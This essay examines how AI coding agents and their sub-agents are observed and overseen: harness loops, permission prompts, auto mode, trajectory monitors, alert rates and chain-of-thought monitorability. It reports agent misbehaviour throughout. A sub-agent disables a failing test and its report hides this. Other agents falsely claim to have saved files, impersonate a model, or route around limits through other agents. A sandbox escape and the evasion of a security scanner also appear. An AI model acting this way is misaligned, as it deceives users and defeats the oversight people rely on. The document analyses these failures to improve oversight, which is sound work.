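# Transparency and oversight of AI agents that act across systems and create sub-agents

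## How agents act across systems and create sub-agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction. For example, an agent with access to a mail account can send an email that a chatbot could only draft. Many of the agents now in use write software. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read a company's files, change its code, run commands and call online services, and Claude Code can also start other agents to do parts of a job. Transparency concerns what the people around an agent can find out about its activity, and oversight is their ability to intervene in time.

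### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a file or send a message itself, so a second program, the harness, does that on its behalf. Bolin (2026), who works on Codex at OpenAI, describes how the two take turns in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the permissions in force, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, a request for an action such as reading a file or running a command. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool call.

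In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model requests a command that prints the file, the harness runs it and returns the contents, and eventually the model writes that it has added a diagram. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The user reads the final message, but the main product is usually the changed files on the machine. The loop itself does not check that the message matches those files.

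The loop is short enough that *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints a complete version, written for a research prototype, in 18 lines of code. Most of the engineering is in the harness around it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), for example, describes a harness that checks for approval before it runs a call. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a broad structure shared by Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, in which the harness checks after each tool result whether the accumulated text has grown too long. If it has, the harness compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter substitute from which the model continues. This matters to anyone who later wants to follow a run. In Codex, part of the substitute is encrypted, so a person reading the prompt on the user's machine cannot tell exactly what the model has carried over. The model's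 reasoning between calls is also passed on as a readable summary with an encrypted block beside it.

The harness thus determines what the model sees and which calls go through. It usually also writes the log, the stored record of the run. The log's value as evidence depends partly on who could have altered it.

An agent's reach depends on its tools. Many of these connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes an MCP server as a small program that exposes an outside capability, such as a calendar, a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet, to any agent that follows the standard. Each connection brings in another system with its own owner and rules. Codex runs its built-in command tool in a sandbox that restricts which files and network addresses commands can access, but Bolin points out that the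 sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits. One run can therefore pass through several sets of controls without anyone being in charge of all of them.

### Sub-agents

An agent starts another agent through a tool call, which its loop handles like any other. The harness described in *Agents' Last Exam* gives the model tools to spawn, list, wait for and terminate sub-agents, alongside tools for reading files and searching the web. The agent that divides up the task and combines the results is called the orchestrator. Each sub-agent runs its own loop.

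Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build on Claude Code, specifies what information passes between an orchestrator and its sub-agents. The orchestrator sends the sub-agent only a written prompt. The sub-agent also receives its own standing instructions, the project's shared notes and a set of tool definitions. It does not receive the orchestrator's conversation, tool results or instructions unless it is a "fork", which starts from a copy of the conversation so far. The sub-agent's tool calls and their results stay in its own conversation. It returns only its final message, which the orchestrator may summarise again before answering the user.

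Engineers use sub-agents deliberately to keep material out of the main conversation. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends one when a side task would flood that conversation with search results and file contents that nobody will need again. But anyone who follows the run through the orchestrator cannot see that material either. Claude Code keeps each sub-agent's transcript in a separate file and marks messages from a sub-agent with the identifier of the tool call that started it, so a developer who knows where to look can reconstruct the tree of agents.

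The number of agents can grow quickly because the model decides when to start sub-agents and how many, and sub-agents can start their own. By default, Claude Code allows three layers below the main agent and 20 sub-agents at once, with no cap on spending. Sub-agents normally run in the background, so the orchestrator can keep working and receive their reports in a later turn. For bigger jobs, a script can coordinate dozens to hundreds of agents. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models and provides an instruction to discourage this, but adds that an instruction only steers the model. The harness enforces the numerical limits whatever the model decides.

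A developer can also give a sub-agent fewer tools than its parent, such as read-only access for a planning sub-agent. In Claude Code, if the developer doesn't list specific tools, the sub-agent gets every tool available to sub-agents. Whether it also inherits the authority to use those tools is a separate question.

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) raised concerns about sub-agents when few products had them. They argued that each sub-agent adds a point of failure, and that stopping an agent might require stopping its sub-agents too. This was hard because there was no method for determining whether an agent had created any. Claude Code's markings now make this possible for sub-agents started through its own tool. The markings may not help when an agent calls a copy of itself through a web interface, another route that Chan and colleagues mention.

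### An invented example

The following case is invented, and the people and the company in it do not exist.

Ines works in billing at a wholesale company that has given its staff a coding agent. She asks it to fix an error that adds sales tax twice on discounted invoices, and to tell the team. The agent, acting as orchestrator, starts two sub-agents. The *ticket reader* searches support tickets and the company's chat channels to find out when the error occurs. The *code editor* changes the invoicing program. When the code editor finds that the tax calculation relies on an outdated software library, it starts its own sub-agent, the *library updater*, which downloads a newer version from a public registry, installs it and runs the tests.

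One test fails. The library updater disables it and reports that it updated the library and disabled one test, and that all the others pass. The code editor reports to the orchestrator that it corrected the tax calculation and updated a library, and that the tests pass. The orchestrator posts in the team's channel that the invoicing error is fixed.

Meanwhile Karl, a colleague, has asked the same agent to send reminders to customers with overdue invoices. Both tasks run under one company account and draw on the same invoice data. A customer receives a reminder for an amount that still includes the doubled tax.

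Information about the disabled test was lost between the code editor and the orchestrator, although nobody hacked anything and no agent set out to deceive. If Ines asked the orchestrator whether all the tests had passed, it would answer from a report that does not mention the disabled one.

### Who wants to see what

*Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey by Raza, Radwan and colleagues led from the Vector Institute in Canada, lists five groups that require transparency: end users, developers, auditors, regulators and third parties. The deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to use, should be a separate group because it is often accountable for what the agent does.

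| Who | In the example | What they want to see |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ines, and Karl for his own task | What the agent is doing, whether it did what they asked, and what else it changed |
| Deployer | The wholesale company | Every action under its accounts, the request behind each one, and warnings early enough to act on |
| Developer | The maker of the model and harness | Failures and misuse that recur across customers |
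| Outsider | The customer who got the reminder; the registry that supplied the library | Whether an agent is acting, for whom, and where to complain |
| Auditor | A firm that examines the case afterwards | The whole sequence of steps, from records that do not depend on the company's word |
| Regulator | A tax or data protection authority | Whether the company met its duties, and how organisations in general use agents |

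These groups can see very different amounts of an agent's activity. Whoever runs an agent can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, as Chan and colleagues observe, although it may choose not to store them. The provider of a tool sees only the requests that reach its own service. The registry in the example receives a download request but no information about the invoices. Even the developer's view can be limited. Codex's command-line harness runs on the customer's machine and sends its prompts to OpenAI, but OpenAI does not keep the data for customers who have opted into zero data retention.

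Economists have long studied a version of this as the principal-agent problem. A principal, the person or organisation on whose authority someone acts, usually has less information about the work than whoever does it. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies that theory and the common law of agency to AI, asking among other things whether an AI agent may delegate to other agents and how users could monitor the result. With sub-agents, this information gap exists at every layer. Ines has less information than the orchestrator, the orchestrator has less information about the code than the code editor, and the code editor has only the library updater's report on the tests.

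### Visibility, transparency, explainability and oversight

Much of the vocabulary for these problems goes back to Chan and colleagues, who define visibility as "information about where, why, how, and by whom AI agents are used". They chose "visibility" over "transparency" only because they thought it was somewhat more common among regulators. Raza and colleagues use "transparency" more broadly, to include an agent's goals, plans, memory and tool use, as well as methods for explaining its behaviour. It is convenient to separate the two terms, using "transparency" for the general openness of an agent, and of the companies behind it, to the people it affects, and "visibility" for the information about its use that a particular person actually gets.

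Explainability is narrower and concerns whether one can understand why a system generated a particular output. A record showing that the library updater disabled a test at 10:12, during Ines's task, gives the company visibility but does not explain why the model disabled the test instead of repairing the code. The company can restore the test without knowing the reason, but it probably needs to know it to decide whether the agent should work on the payroll system next.

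Oversight requires being able to notice a problem and intervene. Ines could have stopped the agent at any moment but had no reason to, while the customer who noticed the wrong amount had no way to stop it. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) divides oversight into observing agents, detecting failures and intervening before things go wrong, so timing matters too. The paper cites an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. With sub-agents, an order to stop also has to reach the library updater as well as the orchestrator.

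Srikumar and Nguyen accept that restricting agents in advance matters, but they argue against relying on it instead of monitoring, because restrictions work only against failures that someone has predicted. This seems right, though a rule against sub-agents editing tests would have prevented the problem in the example with less effort than any monitor, if someone at the company had thought of it.

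Chan and colleagues proposed three kinds of measure to increase visibility:

- **Agent identifiers** indicate that an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. On a request to an online service, the identifier could be a line in the request's header. An attached "agent card" could add the agent's goals and permissions and the people responsible for it. Karl's customer could have learned from an identifier that an agent sent the reminder.
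- **Real-time monitoring** checks activity as it happens, in order to flag and perhaps block it. Because the decision has to be immediate, it suits clear rules, such as a limit on spending or on the tools an agent may use. An unusually large number of sub-agents could also raise a flag. None of this requires storage: a chat service can filter out harmful messages without keeping the chats.
- **Activity logs** record certain inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct events later. Deployers and tool providers can both keep them. More detail makes a log more useful, and also more expensive and more intrusive.

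Chan and colleagues offered these as options for study and did not call for immediate adoption. The scheme relies heavily on deployers. A person who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware bypasses the deployer, so Chan and colleagues look to other parties, such as companies that rent out computing power, to provide some of the missing oversight. Legal scholars have since taken up the term "visibility". Kolt makes it one of three principles for governing AI agents, along with inclusivity and liability.

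### How fast tool use has grown

In 2024 much of this was anticipation. Srikumar and Nguyen support their case for urgency with a figure from 2026: between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of "action" tools in agents' tool use rose from 27% to 65%. The number comes from Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, who collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and had a language model sort them into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Human checkers agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time. (A caption in the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a web summary of the same study, has the rise starting from 24%.)

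Stein measured use by monthly downloads of software packages, which were available for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. A tool that an agent calls a thousand times after one installation therefore counts once, and remotely hosted tools don't count at all. Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what they run in routine production. The shift toward action tools also reflects demand more than supply, since they make up only 36% of the tools published. Still, the shift was larger among tools from registered companies, where action tools rose from 21% to 71% of downloads, which makes it hard to attribute the whole trend to hobbyists.

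Total volume grew even faster than the share. Stein estimates that the number of public tools rose from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, and downloads from 80,000 to 14 million. Servers able to execute payments rose from 47 to 1,578. Much of the rise in action tools came from general-purpose ones that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These tell an observer the least about what the agent is doing. A tool for transferring cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but an observer can't tell from a browser tool's name whether the agent will use it to download a necessary file or malware.

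Counts of actual calls are scarcer. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, and more than doubled in August alone. The foundation is an industry body with an interest in the protocol's success, and it gives no absolute number. OpenAI was also extending MCP support in ChatGPT at the time, so part of the increase came from the feature becoming available. But this figure measures calls, which Stein's cannot, and it shows a trend in the same direction.

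None of these numbers is a count of sub-agents. Stein's data show which tools developers install, but not how agents combine them, and Stein leaves tracking orchestration to future work.

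## What the user sees while an agent works

The user can follow an agent's run on a screen, and the product's maker chooses what appears there. Coding agents often run in a terminal, a plain text window where messages, tool calls and requests for permission scroll past in order. In a run with hundreds of tool calls, the few lines that matter would be hard to find, so the products condense what they show.

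### What appears on the screen

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code shows each delegation as a single line with the sub-agent's name and a short description of its task. The documentation also describes a table for users who run several sessions in the background, which marks each session as working, waiting for the user or done. The user can open a row to see the full conversation. "Done" means only that the agent has stopped, so the work may still be wrong.

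Other products follow a similar pattern. OpenClaw posts each sub-agent's result in the chat when it finishes, according to its documentation page *Sub-Agents*. Vellum's personal assistant also reports back when a sub-agent finishes, according to its manual page *Subagent*. An older version of that page described a choice between a silent mode, with no intermediate output, and a verbose one.

The model's reasoning has also become harder to find. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped displaying it by default in Claude Code. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, explained that most people don't look at it and that leaving it out makes the product respond faster. Users can turn it back on, but they get a summary and not the raw chain of thought. (Whether even the raw text reflects how the model reached a decision is a separate problem.)

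Some things don't appear on the screen under any setting. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic withdrew hidden limits on that model after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". After Anthropic leaked about 512,000 lines of code in March 2026, developers also found a part of Claude Code that appears to scan users' prompts for signs of frustration, according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*.

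### The dispute over hidden file names

Another change in February 2026 caused more argument. Claude Code replaced its list of the files it was reading with a count, such as "Read 4 files". In a long Hacker News thread, bcherny defended the change by saying that users had complained of too much output. He wrote that the first version of Claude Code could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, whereas the current one often ran for minutes, hours or days. His team had tried the condensed display internally for over a month, and he said that most users preferred it, though he gave no figures. He conceded that it had "missed the mark" for some users and promised better sub-agent output in the next release.

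The critics mostly wanted file names rather than more text. One used the names to decide when to interrupt and supply missing context. Another, a chief technology officer, wanted to know in the first three seconds which files Claude had opened, because a file with "payment" in its name might belong to the wrong part of the business. Once satisfied, this user would move on to other work. Several asked what anyone could do with the number of files read. Cherny replied that it was a balance and pointed them to the "verbose" setting, which his team had changed to show the file names again. He later agreed that they should probably have renamed the setting.

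I think the critics are right on the narrow point that a count of files takes up a line without showing whether they were the right files. But Cherny's worry about overload is real too. By August, the loudest complaint on two Claude forums was that developers couldn't read what Claude Opus 5 wrote, according to the independent newsletter The Daily Claude (2026). Anthropic released a "Concise" output style that week. Developers at workshops in London had also told Bloomberg that they felt pushed out of the programming process, and had pointed to the missing reasoning text, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026). The two complaints are compatible, because people can get too much prose and still too few of the facts that would make them step in.

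### What a permission request can achieve

A permission request lets the user intervene as well as watch. The harness pauses before a tool call, shows the proposed action and waits for the user to approve or reject it. To make an informed decision, the user needs to understand what the action will do, what it will affect and whether it follows from the original request.

The text of a command often doesn't tell the user enough to decide whether to approve it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared group of computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. A permission request would have shown a plausible command with a job's name in it, and the user would have had no reason to refuse without knowing that the agent had guessed.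 A command can also run a script that the agent wrote earlier, in which case the request shows the script's name but not the dangerous code inside it.

Another problem is that users may approve prompts out of habit. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are safe and deserve approval. Anthropic compares this rate with how users respond to the plans the agent presents before starting work, which they reject 39% of the time. Users may read plans more closely, or they may just reject a plan to ask for a better one.

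Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is more informative because everyone in it faced a command they should have refused. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automated check that replaces most permission requests, blocked 89% of the same commands, and only six testers refused one that it let through.

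There are reasons to expect developers at work to do better than the testers, who had no code of their own at stake. Anthropic was also making the case for auto mode. If people who click through quickly see more prompts, they would make up more of the long sessions, which may explain part of the drop over a session. But a later Anthropic usage study found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which gives them far more time to form a habit of clicking through. Even if real users caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, nearly half would get through.

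Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Anthropic had a model regrade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

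Many people had already stopped answering permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the harness not to ask again about shell commands. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. The harness now returns to manual approval only after auto mode has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users may pay more attention to requests now that they are rare, but the experiment did not test this. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

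Another option is to have the user focus on the plan. Anthropic's tips for heavy users recommend refining the plan first and then letting the agent edit files without asking. This makes sense if people read the plans, but a plan can't cover a problem that the agent discovers halfway through.

### Whether approval extends to sub-agents

Built-in sub-agents in Claude Code and sub-agents in Vellum inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them. *Agents*, a set of independent notes on Claude Code, adds that a sub-agent's own settings can't restore permission checks if the parent bypasses them. A background sub-agent gets its permissions before it starts, and the harness then blocks anything outside them without asking the user.

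In practice, a user's approval of a type of command carries over to sub-agents, but it is much less clear that the user has approved how sub-agents use that permission. Someone who allows an agent to install software has a particular job in mind. A sub-agent can use the same permission for a job the orchestrator created, and the user may have seen only a one-line description of that job.

When Anthropic built auto mode, it found that the orchestrator's instruction appears inside a sub-agent where the user's message would normally be, so every task looks fully authorised. Auto mode therefore checks each task when the orchestrator hands it over, while it is still clear that the orchestrator chose it. A human approver would need to see the task at that point too, along with a list of what the sub-agent may change.

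### How users supervise agents as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed people who signed up for Claude Code after mid-September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

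Anthropic takes this to mean that people stop approving each step and instead watch, ready to intervene. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who stay for 750 sessions are presumably also the ones the product suits best. Some interruptions are not oversight. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

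The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch. Longer turns are harder to watch, and the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among customers using Anthropic's API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the calls and tended to overstate human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower. The agent partly compensates by stopping to ask questions, which Claude Code did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but it can only ask about things it recognizes as uncertain.

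Anthropic concludes from this that regulators shouldn't require a human to approve every action, because doing so would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Its later experiment with the testers supports this conclusion. It recommends instead that users monitor the agent and intervene when needed, and it urges companies to give them "trustworthy visibility". However, Claude Code collapsed its file names and reasoning in the same month that Anthropic published this advice.

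### The agent's own report as evidence

After a long run, the user may read only the final report. An honest report can be incomplete, as in the case of the disabled test, and some reports are false.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects examples that users posted online. One coding agent claimed to have saved files to disk and confirmed it when the user asked twice, but had kept them only in its working memory. The data disappeared when the harness compacted the conversation. Another agent failed to start a different model that the user had requested, and then pretended to be that model for seven hours.

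The study, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, received wide attention for its count of nearly 700 incidents. The centre searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI together with words for deception or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a chat. The search found 3.39 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each of these from 0 to 9 on how strongly it indicated "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer does not share) or related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. Of these, 895 scored 5 or more, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. The count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold.

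Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest qualifying score, which was for cases where the evidence was partial, the behaviour minor or the credibility in some doubt. One scored 8 and none scored 9. The scoring seems reasonable, because on 52 test posts Claude's scores agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other.

The selection of posts is a bigger problem. People on X choose what to share, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues say favours dramatic failures and technically minded users, while confidentiality keeps many developers silent. They think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher. But they have no count of the runs in which nothing went wrong, so they can't give a rate. They also can't tell how much of the rise came from changes in the models' behaviour and how much from wider use or more reporting. Wider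 use could explain a good deal of it, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic.

The data also depend on what products show users. A user will notice a missing folder, but when a sub-agent skips a step inside its own conversation, nothing appears on the main screen for the user to capture. The collection does include a reported case in which an agent that was not allowed to change code used a second agent to do it, but nobody knows how many similar cases went unseen.

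The evidence for several incidents comes partly from the agent's own confession. When the user confronts it, the agent admits, for instance, that it invented results "to sound authoritative". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the confession is also generated text, and a model that tends to agree with its user may confess to a motive it never had. A missing file, a line-by-line comparison of the code before and after, and test output are all better evidence. As Anthropic notes, software is unusually easy to check this way. Users in other fields may need as much expertise to verify the work as to do it.

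### What Ines would see

Suppose the agent in the invoicing example shows what Claude Code shows in auto mode. Ines types her request and sees one line for the ticket reader and another for the code editor. The code editor starts the library updater from within its own conversation, so the main conversation probably doesn't mention the updater. She isn't asked about the disabled test either. As Anthropic described auto mode, the agent can edit files inside the project folder without a check because people can review those edits later, and disabling a test is such an edit. She then reads that the invoicing error is fixed, and nothing on her screen connects her task with Karl's reminders.

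With manual approval, she might have seen two more requests, one to install a library she has never heard of and one to edit a test file. She works in billing and can't judge either. Refusing would have held up the repair she asked for, so she would probably have approved both.

The code difference would show the corrected tax calculation, the library's new version number and a marker that makes the test program skip one test. A programmer could spot the marker quickly, but Ines has little reason to open the code difference. A line in the closing report saying that the agent had disabled a test would be more useful to her, even if she had to ask a colleague what that meant. The harness could produce this line by comparing the list of active tests before and after the run, without relying on the agents' own reports.

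## What operators can monitor during a run

An agent's operator, which may be the developer that hosts the model or the deployer that uses the agent, can use software to monitor a run in real time. The deployer usually sees less than the developer. Chan and colleagues thought real-time monitoring was best suited to clear rules. Developers now also use language models as monitors, because a model can judge whether an action fits the user's request.

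### Actions, sequences and reasoning

A monitor can check each action separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model, describes such a check in Codex called Auto-review. A second model reviews certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks those it considers unsafe. This prevents harm, but the agent has to wait for the verdict, and a command that looks harmless may be one step toward something the user would have refused.

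OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model that was trained to work alone for very long periods and was used by some of OpenAI's staff. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the public contest it was working on asked for results on GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its work publicly. In another run, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and got past a security scanner by taking steps that each looked acceptable on their own.

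OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, or trajectory, to assess what outcome it is heading toward. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity, but it gives no numbers. The model didn't always attempt the same thing in the replay, so chance may explain part of the improvement. The low-severity rating also seems too lenient for one of the missed actions, a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, although the command timed out before it ran.

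A monitor can also read the chain of thought, the text that the model writes as it reasons. This can reveal the purpose of a sequence of actions before the model completes it. In the scanner case, the model said both in its reasoning and to the user that it was working around the scanner.

### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring. Small detectors called activation classifiers check the numerical activity inside the model at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Suspicious cases go to larger automated investigators, which use more computing power. These check the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

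OpenAI uses a monitor to grade the severity of behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Severity 4 covers actions that seem to belong to a broader misaligned plan. According to OpenAI, only false alarms and planted test cases have reached that level.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default, because the activity stops if doubt remains. But the two periods together can take an hour, which may be tolerable in a training run that lasts for days, while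 a typical turn in Claude Code takes less than a minute.

For customers, the monitoring software therefore has to act without waiting for a person. The monitor that OpenAI introduced with Astra in September can automatically pause or end a conversation when it detects a potentially serious problem. In some products, the user can read an explanation and resume the conversation. The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of checking each action before it happens, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

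Coverage also depends on how the customer connects to the model. Some requests to OpenAI's API have no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can check them and send an alert, but it can't join them into one trajectory or pause the conversation. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, but they don't always get a detailed explanation, partly because OpenAI has promised some of them not to retain their data.

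Until this summer, OpenAI's internal monitoring concentrated on its staff's use of frontier models and on its largest runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July, OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. On 7 August it added all other tool use by Astra. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies a lot between workloads. The estimate excludes staff time spent reviewing alerts.

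### Why most alerts can be false

How much review operators need to do depends heavily on how rare bad runs are. Suppose an operator monitors 1,000,000 runs a day, and 1 in 10,000 contains serious misbehaviour. The monitor detects 95% of the bad runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good ones. These numbers are invented, but a monitor with those detection and false-alarm rates would be fairly good.

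There are 100 bad runs, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 good runs, or 9,999. The operator gets 10,094 alerts, of which fewer than 1 in 100 is real. In general, if *p* is the share of runs that are bad, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, reducing *f* helps much more than raising *d*. Perfect detection would add five real alerts a day and leave all 9,999 false ones. The next table keeps detection at 95% and assumes that a person reviews alerts for eight hours a day, at ten minutes per alert.

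| False-alarm rate | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Review hours a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10,094 | 0.9% | 1,682 | 210 |
| 0.1% | 1,095 | 8.7% | 182 | 23 |
| 0.01% | 195 | 49% | 32 | 4 |

Ten minutes is optimistic for a run with hundreds of tool calls. At the 1% rate, a reviewer would also see about 105 false alarms for every real one, and might start dismissing alerts out of habit, much as users approve permission prompts.

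Operators can reduce reviewers' workload by adding a second automated stage. If a slower monitor reads only the 10,094 flagged runs, keeps 90% of the real cases and passes on 5% of the false ones, reviewers get about 585 alerts, of which 15% are real. However, the system then misses 14 or 15 bad runs a day instead of five. The lighter workload is probably why OpenAI runs cheap detectors on everything and uses its expensive investigators only on what those detectors flag.

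OpenAI has published flag rates for its own agents in a simulation. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff, had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn, and used a model to simulate the tools' responses. The monitor then graded the results. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 for Sol (0.135%). In one flagged case, Astra had been asked to investigate duplicate notifications. It found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking. Flags at severity 1 or 2, which include overstating success, were far more common, appearing on 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol.

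The 0.063% figure includes both real and false alarms, so the false-alarm rate at that severity can't have been much higher. At Astra's rates, a million tasks a day would produce about 630 serious flags and about 136,000 minor ones. A team could review only the serious ones. The rates may differ in live use. The simulation was realistic enough that a model asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, but Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs. OpenAI also warns that its staff's tasks differ from those of its customers.

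### Whether the chain of thought can be relied on

Reading an agent's reasoning should help most when its actions alone are ambiguous. A poor answer, for example, could be deliberate or an honest mistake, whereas a deleted database is alarming by itself. In 2025 experiments, OpenAI gave agents partly written programs and told them to make all the tests pass. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning, actions and final outputs was very good at noticing when they tried to subvert the tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) later introduced a broader set of evaluations and reported that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

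The argument for monitoring a model's reasoning holds only if the model writes its reasoning down, the text reflects the computation that produced the behaviour, and training doesn't teach the model to hide what matters. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo notes.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra (September 2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than Sol. Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer what a model did from the evidence the monitor sees. In the evaluations, an agent does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the agent did. Some tests include a planted hint, and the monitor must judge whether it changed the agent's answer. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor detects with the share of clean cases it correctly clears, so a monitor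 can't do well by flagging everything. Astra scored lower than Sol when the monitor read only the reasoning, and generally lower when it read everything. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only actions, though partly because it was worse at hiding its misbehaviour.

#### Does the text exist?

Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought than Sol, with more of them empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length.

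Astra can also solve harder maths problems than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found that, with no written reasoning, Astra has a 50% chance of solving a problem that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

Difficult work still seems to show up in an agent's record. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve difficult maths problems while it wrote software, choosing problems that Astra needs at least 1,000 tokens to solve. A monitor with access to the full record detected this every time. Monitoring the reasoning is therefore most useful for long, difficult tasks, and much less useful for misbehaviour that needs little thought.

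Deployers also get only summaries of the agent's reasoning. In the institute's tests, up to 80% of the summaries it had planned to use for monitoring were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. If the same happens in ordinary use, a deployer running its own monitor would have to rely mainly on the agent's actions.

#### Does it reflect the computation that matters?

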